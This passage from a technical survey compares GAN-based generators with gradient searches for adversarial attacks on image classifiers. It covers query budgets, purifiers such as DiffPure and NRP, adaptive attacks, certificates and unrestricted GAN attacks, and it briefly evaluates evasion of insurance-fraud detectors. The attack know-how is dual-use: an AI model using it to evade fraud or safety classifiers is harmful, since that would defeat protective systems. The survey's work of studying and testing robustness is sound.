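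Huang and Zhang allowed 50,000 queries per picture at ε = 0.03125. The table gives success rates and average query counts for attacks that make four ImageNet classifiers label a picture "tench", a kind of fish. Trans-NES runs ordinary NES starting from a picture that PGD made on the substitutes, and Trans-P-RGF also uses the substitutes' gradients to guide its search.

| Target | NES | Trans-NES | Trans-P-RGF | TREMBA |
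|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 94.9% (12,283) | 96.3% (6,854) | 98.1% (2,262) | 98.5% (853) |
| ResNet-34 | 93.9% (14,418) | 96.0% (8,737) | 93.6% (6,309) | 96.4% (1,206) |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.7% (12,538) | 96.6% (8,627) | 94.7% (7,263) | 98.5% (1,124) |
| MobileNet-v2 | 97.8% (10,276) | 98.0% (9,375) | 91.6% (10,048) | 99.2% (1,210) |

With so many queries, TREMBA's success rate was at most two percentage points above that of the best alternative. Its main benefit was that it needed between an eighth and a third as many queries as the most query-efficient rival on each target. Its lead in success was larger on adversarially trained networks. It succeeded on 42.7% of images on a CIFAR-10 network and 49.6% on an ImageNet network, 9 and 11 points ahead of the next best method.

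AutoZOOM also searches a compressed space, but its decoder was trained only to reconstruct ordinary images, and it succeeded on 26% of images against VGG-19. TREMBA's higher success rate suggests that compression alone is not enough and that the adversarial objective used to train its decoder helps.

A compact search doesn't require a generator either. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) runs a gradient attack on up to 20 substitutes at once and uses the target's answers to adjust each substitute's weight, so it searches over at most 20 numbers. It reports a success rate of over 90% with an average of three queries per picture. This shows that NES is too weak a baseline for deciding whether a generator is worth training. It doesn't prove that adjusting the weights is a better method than TREMBA, which used only four substitutes in the ImageNet tests above.

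### What counts as an equal number of queries

Huang and Zhang's query figures are not plain averages. If a method has success rate s and uses q queries on its successes, they report

$$\bar q = \frac{(s_{max}-s)\,q_{max} + s\,q}{s_{max}}$$

where s_max is the best success rate of any method in the test and q_max is the 50,000-query limit. The formula charges a method the full limit for the successes it lacks compared with the best one. On the CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, the reported average for NES is 24,521, but about 12,400 of that is the penalty. Its successful attacks took roughly 16,200 queries each, still far more than TREMBA's 2,528. The adjustment prevents a method from looking efficient because it succeeds only on easy pictures. However, its result depends on the limit, so nobody should compare these figures with Square Attack's averages, which leave out failures.

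Comparing attacks at equal query counts is also unfair if one starts with more information. Suya and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which ODS-RGF, which used four substitute models, needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which used none. They gave Square Attack the same substitutes by first trying pictures made by a gradient attack on them, then running Square Attack only on the pictures that failed to transfer.

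| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no substitutes | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after a transfer attack | 100% | 117 |

This simple combination would be the natural comparison for TREMBA, but the TREMBA paper's ImageNet tables don't include any version of Square Attack, which appeared a month later. Huang and Zhang did give Trans-NES and Trans-P-RGF the same substitutes as TREMBA, but TREMBA also had 49,000 ImageNet pictures for training its generator. AdvGAN requires even more. In Suya and colleagues' classification, it needs the target's full scores and plentiful data similar to the target's training data, whereas Square Attack needs no data.

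Results should be read alongside the query limit. Square Attack's 88.25% on the MNIST challenge came from 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each, or as many as a million queries for a picture that was never misclassified. This is a good test of the network's robustness, but weak evidence of what an attacker could do against a service that might block them after a few hundred queries. Some tests are so easy that they need almost no queries. In Suya and colleagues' tests, Square Attack's random first query, made without feedback, fooled Inception-v3 on about 35% of pictures. To avoid such easy tests, they recommend targeted attacks, smaller query budgets and adversarially trained targets.

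They also recommend reporting the attacker's own computing time. Among label-only attacks, one that models the target to choose each query did best when queries were scarce, but a simpler search called RayS succeeded more often in the same running time. For a generator, a full report would list the queries and time used for training separately from those used for each picture. *BlackboxBench* (2023) provides common code for 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks, which would make it easier to run the search attacks in such a comparison.

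### Classifiers with no usable gradients

A decision tree classifies by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an insurance claim exceeds $5,000. Raising the claim from $4,000 to $4,001 doesn't affect the result, which changes abruptly only when the claim crosses the threshold. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow even if the attacker knows the entire tree.

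An attacker can still use gradient search by training a neural network to copy the tree and running PGD on the copy. A generator also has to train against a copy, or else learn from rewards instead of gradients. Random search can work on the tree directly. It can also beat gradient search on a neural network whose gradients are misleading. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 2.0, PGD with 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 59.8%, while Square Attack, a random search, reduced it to 16.7%.

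In 2017, before AdvGAN, Hu and Tan described MalGAN, which uses a GAN to evade malware detectors. Xiao and colleagues cite it as earlier work. Unlike an altered image, an altered malware program must still run, so a limit on pixel changes has no direct equivalent. Suya and colleagues warn that little evidence supports choosing a malware attack based on results from image classifiers. For language models, researchers also compare trained prompt generators with gradient searches over tokens (the word fragments a model reads), though few of these generators are GANs.

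The highest recent success rate on a tree-based target is 0.99, reported in *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection* (Pang and Li, 2025). The paper reports this rate against two fraud detectors: XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. The generator turns random numbers into an insurance record and learns from the output of a surrogate detector. The dataset has 1,000 records, 200 of them for testing. The table shows the detectors' accuracy, with the baseline attacks' changes limited to 0.5.

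| Attack | LSTM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.814 |
| Random noise | 0.295 | 0.07 |
| FGSM | 0.295 | not tested |
| PGD | 0.297 | not tested |
| GAN | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On XGBoost, the GAN was compared only with random noise, which already flipped about 91% of the correct predictions, so the test can't show whether a GAN is a strong attack. Pang and Li left out the gradient attacks because XGBoost has no gradients, but they could have run PGD on their LSTM and tried the resulting adversarial examples on XGBoost. The LSTM figures are also doubtful because PGD did no better than noise there, which suggests a faulty search, misleading gradients or changes too large for their direction to matter.

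The attacks also had different tasks. PGD and noise had to alter a real record within a limit, while the generator produced a new record with no stated limit. A made-up record has no true label, so calling it a successful fraud assumes that it describes a fraudulent claim. By that measure, an ordinary honest claim would also count as a success, even though a working detector should pass it. To support the 0.99, the experiment would need to start from known fraudulent claims, keep the facts that make them fraudulent, and give the generator and a random search the same number of queries.

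## Repeating the comparison against each type of defence

The choice of defence can determine whether a generator or a gradient search succeeds more often. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, the CDA generator's success rate was 49 percentage points higher than PGD's when the purifier DiffPure cleaned the pictures first, but 75 points lower with another purifier, NRP. Neither attack took the defence into account, and a gradient search designed for DiffPure succeeds far more often than PGD did here.

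### How the defences work

Input pre-processing changes the picture before it reaches the classifier. Bit-depth reduction rounds every colour value to one of a few levels. The benchmark uses two bits, which gives four levels. If evenly spaced, these would be 0, 85, 170 and 255. Raising a value from 100 to 116 then has no effect, because both round to 85. Raising a value from 120 to 136 moves the rounded value from 85 to 170, which makes the change about five times as large. Two other methods use randomness. Pixel deflection replaces some pixels with near neighbours and then smooths the result, while resizing and padding changes the picture's size slightly and adds a border of zeros.

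Purification uses a second network to clean the picture. HGD trains a denoiser so that the classifier's middle layers respond to the cleaned picture as they would to the original. NRP compares both pixels and features during training, and it learns from adversarial pictures made with a feature loss. DiffPure uses a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. It first adds noise to the attacked picture x′:

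$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x' + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,n$$

Here n is random Gaussian noise, and a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps t grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise and, ideally, the adversarial perturbation.

Whether that works depends on the attack's pattern. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 50 on the 0 to 255 scale and the attack changes each of 100 neighbouring pixels by 16. Averaging over the block reduces the noise's standard deviation to about 5. If the attack raises every pixel, the block's average rises by 16, which is well above the noise, so the model will tend to keep the change as part of the picture. If the attack raises half the pixels and lowers the other half, the average doesn't change and the pattern is hard to tell from noise.

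Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. Zhao and colleagues tested three ImageNet networks of this kind. AT was trained on 30-step PGD images with perturbations of up to 8/255, FD has added layers that denoise the features, and AT2 was trained on perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 3.0. PubDef also trains on adversarial images, but generates them using 24 public networks because it is designed to stop transfer attacks.

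Randomised smoothing, which appears only in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, classifies many noisy copies of the picture and returns the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+n) = c\big), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise level σ sets a trade-off. More noise makes the vote harder to overturn but also makes the individual answers less accurate.

### The benchmark of 11 defences

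In the version of the benchmark published in September 2025, Zhao and colleagues tested 23 attacks (18 gradient searches and five generators) and a PGD baseline against 11 defences. They used a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 5,000 ImageNet photographs that four ordinary convolutional networks all classified correctly.

The table gives the highest success rate in each group. PI is a momentum attack that looks one step ahead, and IAA alters the substitute's activation functions and skip connections. RFA runs PGD on an adversarially trained substitute, and "mild" marks a version whose substitute had only light adversarial training. Clean error is the share of unattacked pictures that the defended classifier gets wrong.

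| Target | Clean error | PGD | Best gradient search | Best generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, undefended | 0% | 43.6% | 89.2% (RFA, mild) | 99.2% (GAPF) |
| Bit-depth reduction | 10.9% | 100% | 100% (several) | 99.5% (GAPF) |
| Pixel deflection | 2.7% | 100% | 100% (several) | 100% (CDA) |
| Resizing and padding | 5.9% | 98.2% | 100% (DIM, TIM) | 99.8% (GAPF) |
| HGD | 2.0% | 84.5% | 99.9% (IAA) | 99.9% (CDA) |
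| NRP | 9.8% | 78.9% | 93.3% (PI) | 36.2% (TTP) |
| DiffPure | 8.3% | 13.1% | 69.4% (RFA) | 62.0% (CDA) |
| AT | 22.2% | 22.1% | 62.0% (RFA) | 26.0% (CDA) |
| FD | 18.6% | 18.6% | 53.4% (RFA) | 22.6% (CDA) |
| AT2 | 23.0% | 61.2% | 87.3% (RFA) | 73.2% (CDA) |
| PubDef | 4.6% | 48.7% | 95.7% (IAA) | 99.3% (GAPF) |
| Google Cloud Vision | – | 55% | 79% (IAA) | 94% (GAPF) |

Picking the best attack after seeing the results favours the gradient searches, because the comparison includes more of them. An attacker who had to choose one attack in advance would have a lower success rate than either of the last two columns shows. For example, GAPF did best on PubDef but scored only 28.9% on DiffPure.

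Over five runs on 1,000 pictures, 16 of the attacks produced identical results, and the standard deviation of the others never exceeded 1.3 percentage points. However, these runs don't measure how much retraining the generators from new starting weights would change the results.

### The classifier behind the defence

A pre-processing filter or purifier needs a classifier behind it, and the choice of classifier affects which attack has the advantage. Zhao and colleagues don't name the classifier behind the three pre-processing methods, but PGD's results suggest that it was ResNet-50, the substitute itself. PGD succeeded on 98 to 100% of pictures against these methods, compared with 79.6% on an undefended DenseNet-121 and 72.7% on VGG-19. Filtering the pictures is unlikely to make a transfer attack more successful than it was with no defence.

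If so, PGD had full access to the classifier and lacked only knowledge of the filter. Most of the generators had less access. The results are labelled ResNet-50, but according to the list of settings, GAP, CDA, GAPF and BIA were trained using the larger ResNet-152, and only TTP was trained using ResNet-50. The pre-processing rows therefore show that these filters barely hinder an attack at 16/255, but they don't show which type of attack transfers better.

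The settings also list a wide ResNet-152 with HGD and Wide ResNet-50-2 with DiffPure, both from the same family as the substitutes. The wide ResNet-152 is more similar to the generators' substitute than to PGD's, which may have helped the generators against HGD. For NRP, the settings name no classifier and list only a ResNet with 1.2 million parameters, which is presumably the purifier.

### What a robust substitute adds

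RFA's results show how much of the gap can come from the substitute. An ordinary network responds to faint, fine-grained patterns, and PGD exploits them. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to these patterns, so an attack on it has to change features that robust networks also rely on. The mild version of RFA used a substitute trained with a Euclidean limit of 0.1, and the other version used a substitute trained with a limit of 8/255 per pixel.

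| Attack | DenseNet-121, undefended | DiffPure | AT | NRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 13.1% | 22.1% | 78.9% |
| RFA, mild | 99.1% | 43.8% | 24.8% | 34.8% |
| RFA | 77.7% | 69.4% | 62.0% | 21.0% |
| GAPF | 99.6% | 28.9% | 23.4% | 14.3% |
| CDA | 99.2% | 62.0% | 26.0% | 3.9% |

Changing the substitute raised a gradient search's success rate against DiffPure by 56 points, more than CDA's lead over PGD. On undefended networks, RFA, which uses the more robust substitute, did slightly worse than PGD on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, but much better on Inception-v3 (81.1% against 43.6%) and ViT (73.3% against 21.2%).

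Zhao and colleagues attribute the DiffPure results to the fine-grained Gaussian noise that DiffPure adds and removes, which works poorly against the smooth, large-scale patterns that generators tend to produce. RFA's changes are also smooth. Using a generator is not enough for a high success rate, though, since GAPF did only about as well as two feature-based gradient searches, FIA (28.5%) and NAA (29.2%).

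The attacks also differ in how much of the same budget they use. The benchmark reports the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure that falls as the average squared change grows. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an average PSNR of P corresponds to a typical change of roughly

$$\text{typical change} \approx 10^{-P/20}$$

PGD's 28.1 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 10/255, CDA's 24.2 to 15.7/255 and RFA's 24.5 to 15.1/255. CDA therefore changes almost every value by almost the full 16/255. The size of the change alone can't explain success on DiffPure, because MI-FGSM's typical change was 14.6/255 but its success rate was only 21.4%. The attacks also differed in visibility despite their equal budgets. Ten graduate students compared 3,000 pairs of attacked pictures and generally rated those from generators lowest in quality.

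### Adversarial training

On AT, the five generators scored between 21.7% and 26.0%, so, like PGD, they caused few or no errors beyond those the network already made on clean inputs. RFA scored 62.0%, about 40 points above the clean error, and its margin on FD was 35 points.

These are large margins for attacks on networks designed to resist PGD, but the test allowed twice the change that AT and FD were trained to resist. The mismatch was greater for AT2, because changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture by 16/255 gives a Euclidean length of 24.3, eight times AT2's training limit. This probably explains why AT2 had a 61.2% error rate even on PGD's pictures.

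The benchmark doesn't show whether a generator is inherently worse than RFA on such networks, because none of its generators trained on an adversarially trained substitute. An experimenter could run CDA's training on RFA's substitute without changing the method. The resulting generator might still do badly, since the generators that Wang and Yu trained directly on a robust CIFAR-10 classifier performed poorly even with its gradients. But their poor performance could come from training on a robust network, which can't explain the benchmark's results because its generators never did so.

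In 2026, Wang and colleagues published results for the same kinds of defence, using the same budget and much stronger gradient searches. The table lists GAPF under its other name, LTP.

| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | Randomised smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradient searches** | | | | | |
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
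| L2T | 48.6% | 85.5% | 39.6% | 80.2% | 42.1% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 93.2% | 85.7% | 86.4% | 75.3% |
| **Generators** | | | | | |
| GE-AdvGAN | 41.2% | 73.5% | 36.0% | 59.8% | 45.3% |
| DSVA | 42.5% | 72.7% | 33.2% | 15.3% | 46.9% |
| CDA | 42.1% | 94.8% | 31.3% | 70.8% | 32.5% |
| LTP | 41.1% | 97.3% | 29.4% | 69.8% | 26.0% |

This benchmark doesn't report clean error. Many weak attacks score close to 40% against adversarial training and 26 to 28% against smoothing, so the networks probably misclassify nearly that many pictures without an attack. If so, the generators again cause almost no new errors against adversarial training, while OPS and DRA cause many.

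The targeted results support this, because ordinary mistakes rarely match the attacker's chosen label. Against adversarial training, OPS produced the chosen label on 45.2% of pictures, while the generators TTP and M3D each did so on 0.2%. OPS is also the most successful attack on DiffPure in this table. It used an ordinary ResNet-50 as its substitute, so a gradient search can succeed against DiffPure without an adversarially trained substitute.

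### PubDef and a commercial service

On PubDef, GAPF's success rate was 99.3%, compared with 95.7% for IAA, 85.5% for DIM and 48.7% for PGD. Most of GAPF's 51-point lead over PGD therefore comes from using PGD as the baseline. Both types of attack can defeat PubDef at the budget used here, but its designers tested it at 4/255, a quarter of that budget, so these results don't show that it fails within its intended limit.

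The attacker had less information about Google Cloud Vision, because its architecture and training data were unknown. Zhao and colleagues sent it 100 pictures per attack. PGD changed the service's top answer on 55 pictures and GAPF on 94. The four untargeted generators had the most successes, with 80 to 94 each, ahead of IAA with 79.

With samples of 100, the standard errors are about 5 points for PGD and 2.4 for GAPF, so chance is unlikely to explain the 39-point gap, though it could explain GAP's one-point lead over IAA. It is less clear what the 55% and 94% success rates measure. The service uses its own labels, and any new top answer counted as a success, so a change from one reasonable description to another would count. No test with random noise shows how often that happens. The comparison also omits OPS and the other recent searches.

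### Conflicting results on NRP

Zhao and colleagues attribute the generators' failure on NRP to the fact that it was trained to remove the smooth patterns of a feature-based attack, which resemble those of generators. NRP did worse on the fine-grained patterns of most gradient searches. The attacks' patterns are recognisable enough that a separate network, trained to identify which attack had altered a picture, was right 60.4% of the time across all 24 attacks and every time for the generators.

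The 2026 results don't fit this explanation well. CDA succeeded on 70.8% of pictures against NRP, compared with 3.9% in the earlier benchmark, and LTP on 69.8%, compared with 14.3%. Adding momentum to a gradient search also had opposite effects in the two benchmarks, cutting the success rate from 78.9% to 49.4% in the earlier one but raising it from 42.3% to 58.5% in the later one.

Oddly, in the earlier figures the system with NRP classified attacked pictures more accurately than unaltered ones. Its error rate was 9.8% on clean pictures, but 3.9% under CDA, 2.6% under BIA and 2.0% under GAP. This could happen if the clean test used a different procedure, or if NRP always removes a certain pattern, which would damage a clean picture and restore an attacked one.

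Neither paper identifies the classifier behind NRP, and Wang and colleagues don't describe their version of the purifier. Differences in either could change the results, as could differences between the trained generators. NRP can also remove some generators' patterns in the 2026 benchmark, since DSVA scored only 15.3%. The cause is unknown, but an experimenter could look for it by running the same set of CDA pictures through both versions of the defence with the same classifier. Different success rates would point to the purifier, and equal rates would point to the generators or the classifiers.

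Until then, the NRP results can't support a general claim about either type of attack. The evidence on DiffPure is more consistent. In both benchmarks, CDA beat the basic gradient searches, and a stronger search beat every generator. CDA's success rate still varied from 62.0% to 32.5%.

### Gradient searches designed for the purifier

In all these benchmark tests, the attacker ignored the purifier. An adaptive attack includes the purifier P in the loss, L(f(P(x′)), y), and searches for a picture x′ that still fools the classifier f after purification. Its gradient has to pass through both the purifier and the classifier.

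BPDA, the approach that needs the least compute, runs the purifier normally but computes the gradient as if the purifier left the image unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this works fairly well for blurring and JPEG compression, which leave most of an image unchanged. Diffusion purifiers alter even clean images substantially, so the approximation gives the search poor directions.

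Computing the true gradient is difficult because a diffusion purifier runs a large network many times. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists the obstacles as memory use, gradients that vanish or explode along the chain of steps, and large randomness in the output. Its attack reduces memory use by processing the chain in segments, and adds a loss on the purifier's reconstructions to keep the gradient useful.

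These difficulties affected DiffPure's original evaluation. The DiffPure paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a version of AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). That test approximated the gradient to save memory, and *ADBM* (2024) cites later work that found the approximation flawed. Gradient checkpointing makes the full gradient practical to compute by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest. *ADBM* found that even improved attacks had tested DiffPure insufficiently, and it stresses using enough search steps and random samples.

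The usual way to handle randomness is to average the gradient over several runs of the purifier, known as expectation over transformation (EOT). *VideoPure* (2025) gives the identity behind it, which in terms of the purifier reads

$$\nabla_{x'}\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(P_r(x')), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_{x'} L(f(P_r(x')), y)\big]$$

where r stands for the purifier's random choices. The average can hide a successful attack. Suppose the gradient at a pixel is +4 for half of the random choices and −4 for the other half. The average is zero, so the search stands still, although following either half might fool the classifier half the time. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, describe this as a gradient dilemma and avoid it by concentrating on the purifications that are vulnerable.

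An attack that works half the time is dangerous if the attacker can submit the same picture again. If each submission succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

For p = 0.2, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 89%. Testing each picture only once would give a success rate of 20%. The comparison with a generator should therefore allow both attacks the same number of submissions, and count how often unaltered pictures are misclassified at least once in that many attempts.

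In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attribute earlier claims of robustness to inaccurate gradients and to testing only one random purification. They also argue that an adaptive search attacks the diffusion model more than the classifier, causing the purifier to produce the adversarial image. Once they accounted for repeated submissions, they found that diffusion purification "collapses".

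*Keep It Real* (2025) reports a small test of PGD on 64 correctly classified pictures, with the gradient computed through an entire diffusion purifier. After 100 steps, worst-case accuracy was 14.1% (nine pictures), a success rate of about 86%. This rate apparently counts a picture as lost if the classifier got it wrong at any point in the run, so it includes some chance errors from the purifier. It is still far higher than PGD's 13.1% success rate on DiffPure in the transfer benchmark. PGD had access to neither the purifier nor the target classifier in that benchmark, so its low success rate there is not evidence that gradient search is weak against DiffPure.

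A newer attack from Kassis and colleagues makes smooth changes to an image and limits how different it looks, but not how much each pixel changes. *TARO* (2026) reports that the attack reduced a DiffPure variant's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.0%, in tests using 64 images and three trials. TARO's own purifier was substantially more robust. Because this attack has no fixed ε, its success rate isn't directly comparable to CDA's at 16/255.

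### Training a generator through a purifier

The adaptive attacks above are all gradient searches. Nothing in the mathematics prevents the same approach for a generator. Its training would maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_r\Big[L\big(f(P_r(x_k + G_w(x_k))),\ y_k\big)\Big]$$

where w stands for the generator's weights. Each training picture could pass through a new random purification, so training would average over the randomness without repeating every picture many times. It could also suffer from the dilemma described above, with opposing gradients cancelling out.

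Computing time is the main practical obstacle. The successful attack in *Keep It Real* used two A100 graphics cards for two days, which is 96 GPU hours for 64 pictures, or 1.5 per picture. If each of the 100 steps used one gradient, a gradient took about 54 seconds. CDA's training on paintings needs at least 800,000 gradients, which would take 12,000 GPU hours at that speed. CDA's generator would therefore save time over the search only after about 8,000 pictures, and only if it were equally successful. Faster code or a purifier with fewer denoising steps would shorten both.

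A network that imitates the purifier with less computation could also supply the gradients. *Keep It Real* trained a U-Net, a common type of picture-to-picture network, to copy the purifier's output and used it to attack 100 pictures at 8/255. The experiment took roughly 2,000 GPU hours, much of it to create training examples, and the paper describes only the later attack with the full gradient as successful. An inaccurate copy would also give a generator wrong gradients. An accurate copy would be more useful for training a generator than for a search on a few pictures, because training uses so many gradients.

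A generator trained without the purifier may still get past it, as CDA did. A fair test of whether purifier-aware training helps would compare that generator, a second version trained through the purifier, and an adaptive PGD search, using the same images, classifier and budget.

### What a certificate implies for both attacks

Randomised smoothing can provide a certificate, a proof that no change below a certain size will alter the classifier's answer on a given picture. If the winning label has probability p under the noise, and p is above one half, the standard certificate covers every change with a Euclidean length below

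$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. Inside that radius the success rate is zero for a gradient search and a generator alike, however much computing time or information the attacker has. In practice the defender estimates p from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee carries a small, chosen probability of error.

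A radius of 0.64 is much smaller than the transfer benchmarks' budget. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture, it allows a change of about 0.4 levels per value on the 256-level scale, while the attacks could change each value by up to 16 levels. The success rates of 69.4% for OPS and 85.7% for DRA against smoothing therefore don't contradict such a certificate. Wang and colleagues report no certified radii, so we can't tell from their figures how many pictures were protected against smaller changes.

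When certificates do cover the tested budget, they also limit the gap between the attacks. If A is the clean accuracy and C the share of all pictures that are both correctly classified and certified, the success rate on initially correct pictures can't exceed

$$1 - \frac{C}{A}$$

With a clean accuracy of 70% and a certified share of 50%, the limit on attack success is 28.6% of the initially correct pictures. If a gradient search already succeeds on 25% of them, a generator can beat it by at most 3.6 percentage points. The certificate sets no lower limit on the generator's success rate, which could be zero.

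## When the generator is not held to a small perturbation

On one adversarially trained MNIST network, *AT-GAN* reports a success rate of 91.4% for its GAN-based attack and 5.9% for PGD. But PGD could change each pixel by at most 0.3, while the GAN-based attack was unrestricted, meaning it had no such limit. It drew new digits that didn't have to resemble any existing picture. On an undefended network of the same design, the success rate was 100% for PGD and 98.7% for the GAN-based attack.

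### Searching a GAN's input

Song and colleagues start with a GAN that draws a picture g(z, y) from random numbers z and a requested label y. During training, an extra classifier c also learns to label the pictures. The attacker then freezes the GAN and looks for a z whose picture fools the target f. To get a 3 that the target reads as an 8, the attacker draws a random starting point z⁰, requests a 3, and follows the gradient to lower

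$$-\log f(y_t \mid g(z,y_s)) + a \cdot \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\,\max(0,\ |z_i-z_i^0|-r) - b \log c(y_s \mid g(z,y_s))$$

y_s is the requested label (3), y_t is the wrong label (8), and a and b are weights. The first term pushes the target towards "8". The second, an average over the numbers in z, keeps z near its starting point so that different starts give different pictures. The third favours pictures that the GAN's classifier still labels as a 3. The tolerance r applies to changes in z, not to pixels, and a small change in z can move a whole pen stroke.

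The search uses the target's gradients throughout. According to *AT-GAN*, the search took at least 2.5 minutes to make 1,000 images, compared with 1.8 seconds for PGD.

The table gives Song and colleagues' results on three adversarially trained networks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the CelebA network labels celebrity faces as female or male. The last column shows results for a version of the attack that also adds pixel noise, up to the same limit as PGD.

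| Network | PGD's limit | PGD | GAN search | GAN search with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (Mądry and colleagues) | 0.3 | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 0.03 | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

Song and colleagues call the two sets of rates "not directly comparable", and they included PGD only to show how robust the networks were. PGD had the easier goal, since any wrong label counted as a success, but its perturbations had to stay within a small bound.

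The GAN search's pictures were also specific to the network under attack. An ordinary ResNet correctly labelled 92.7% of the pictures that had fooled the MNIST network without added noise, compared with 99.3% of normal test pictures.

### Retraining the GAN

The attack in *AT-GAN* replaces the search with training. It first trains a GAN to draw normal pictures of each class, then copies the generator and retrains the copy to fool the target. If G₀ is the original generator and G the copy, the second stage lowers

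$$\alpha\, H\big(f(G(z,y)),\, y_t\big) + \beta\, \|G_0(z,y)+\rho-G(z,y)\|_2$$

averaged over random inputs z, where H is the cross-entropy loss and ρ is a little random noise. The first term rewards the wrong label y_t. The second keeps each picture close to what the original generator would have drawn from the same input. That is only a soft penalty, so nothing fixes the size of the change.

Once trained, the attack generator runs without the target, and it made 1,000 images in 0.2 seconds. The table shows success rates on networks trained against iterative attacks such as PGD.

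| Network | PGD's limit | PGD, 20 steps | Song and colleagues' search | AT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 0.3 | 5.9% | 84.6% | 91.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 0.3 | 36.2% | 80.7% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, model C | 0.3 | 9.6% | 87.8% | 90.0% |
| MNIST, model D | 0.3 | 81.1% | 44.5% | 99.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, model A | 0.1 | 30.2% | 82.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA, small convolutional network | 0.015 | 11.4% | 89.8% | 99.6% |

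The last two columns are the more useful comparison, because both attacks use a GAN and neither has a pixel limit. One runs a search for each picture, and the other uses a trained generator. The generator leads on all six networks, but the search was sometimes ahead on other networks with weaker adversarial training, for example by 95.6% to 88.9% on one Fashion-MNIST network. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the search also ran with the weight b set to zero, which turned off the term that protects the requested label.

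Even the pixel-limited attacks had different limits. On the Fashion-MNIST network in the table, a one-step attack with a random start succeeded on 37.8% of pictures, a higher rate than 20-step PGD, but its limit was 0.2, compared with 0.1 for PGD.

### Checking the labels with people

A generated picture has only the label that the attacker requested, and the generator may have drawn something else. If the attacker asks for a 1 and gets a 7, a classifier that answers "7" is right, but an automatic count records a successful attack. The success rate should therefore be

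$$\text{share that fools the classifier} \times \text{share of those with the requested label}$$

and people have to supply the second factor.

Song and colleagues showed each picture to five online workers, who chose a label or "N/A", and took the majority vote. On real MNIST digits, the vote matched the official label 99.6% of the time, so few of the failures should be due to workers' mistakes. In their test on two MNIST networks with certified defences, they used only pictures that fooled the classifier and reported the share that passed the human check as the success rate. This rate would leave out any search that never fooled the classifier, whereas PGD's rate includes every picture it attacked.

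Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, also retrained a GAN to fool a target classifier, but kept the discriminator in the training. They found that the gradients for realism and for fooling the classifier tended to point in opposite directions. When the fooling gradient dominated, almost every picture fooled the classifier but looked visibly unrealistic. They therefore used the ordinary GAN loss alone for some of the training steps.

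The table shows how many pictures failed the label checks. The last two rows come from *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021), which used 2,400 generated scenes of each type.

| Attack | Who judged | Failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, first certified MNIST network | Majority of five | 13.4% |
| Song and colleagues, second certified MNIST network | Majority of five | 11.2% |
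| Song and colleagues, adversarially trained MNIST network | Majority of five | 14.8% |
| Dunn and colleagues, provably robust MNIST network | 100 judges per pair of labels | 20% |
| Dunn and colleagues, ordinary MNIST network | 100 judges per pair of labels | 10% |
| Scenes with altered style | Majority of three | 1.3% |
| Scenes with altered noise inputs | Majority of three | 0.3% |

The averages hide large differences between classes. On the first certified network, workers rejected more than half of the pictures meant to show a 1, but only 3.2% of those meant to show an 8.

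*AT-GAN* reports no check of this kind, although its figures mark a few outputs as unrealistic. If a fifth of its pictures showed the wrong digit, as in Dunn and colleagues' test on a robust network, its success rate on model A would fall from 91.4% to 73.1%. That is still far above PGD's 5.9% but below the GAN search's 84.6%. It is unclear whether the search's pictures passed a check in that experiment. The generator's lead over the search is therefore uncertain.

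### What a defence promises outside the ball

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the right answer within ε of its training pictures. New digits are usually much further away. Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the side turns some pixels along its edges from black to white, a change of almost 1.0, which is well above an ε of 0.3. Dunn and colleagues compared ten generated digits that looked similar to real ones with every training picture. The closest match differed by 0.838 at some pixel.

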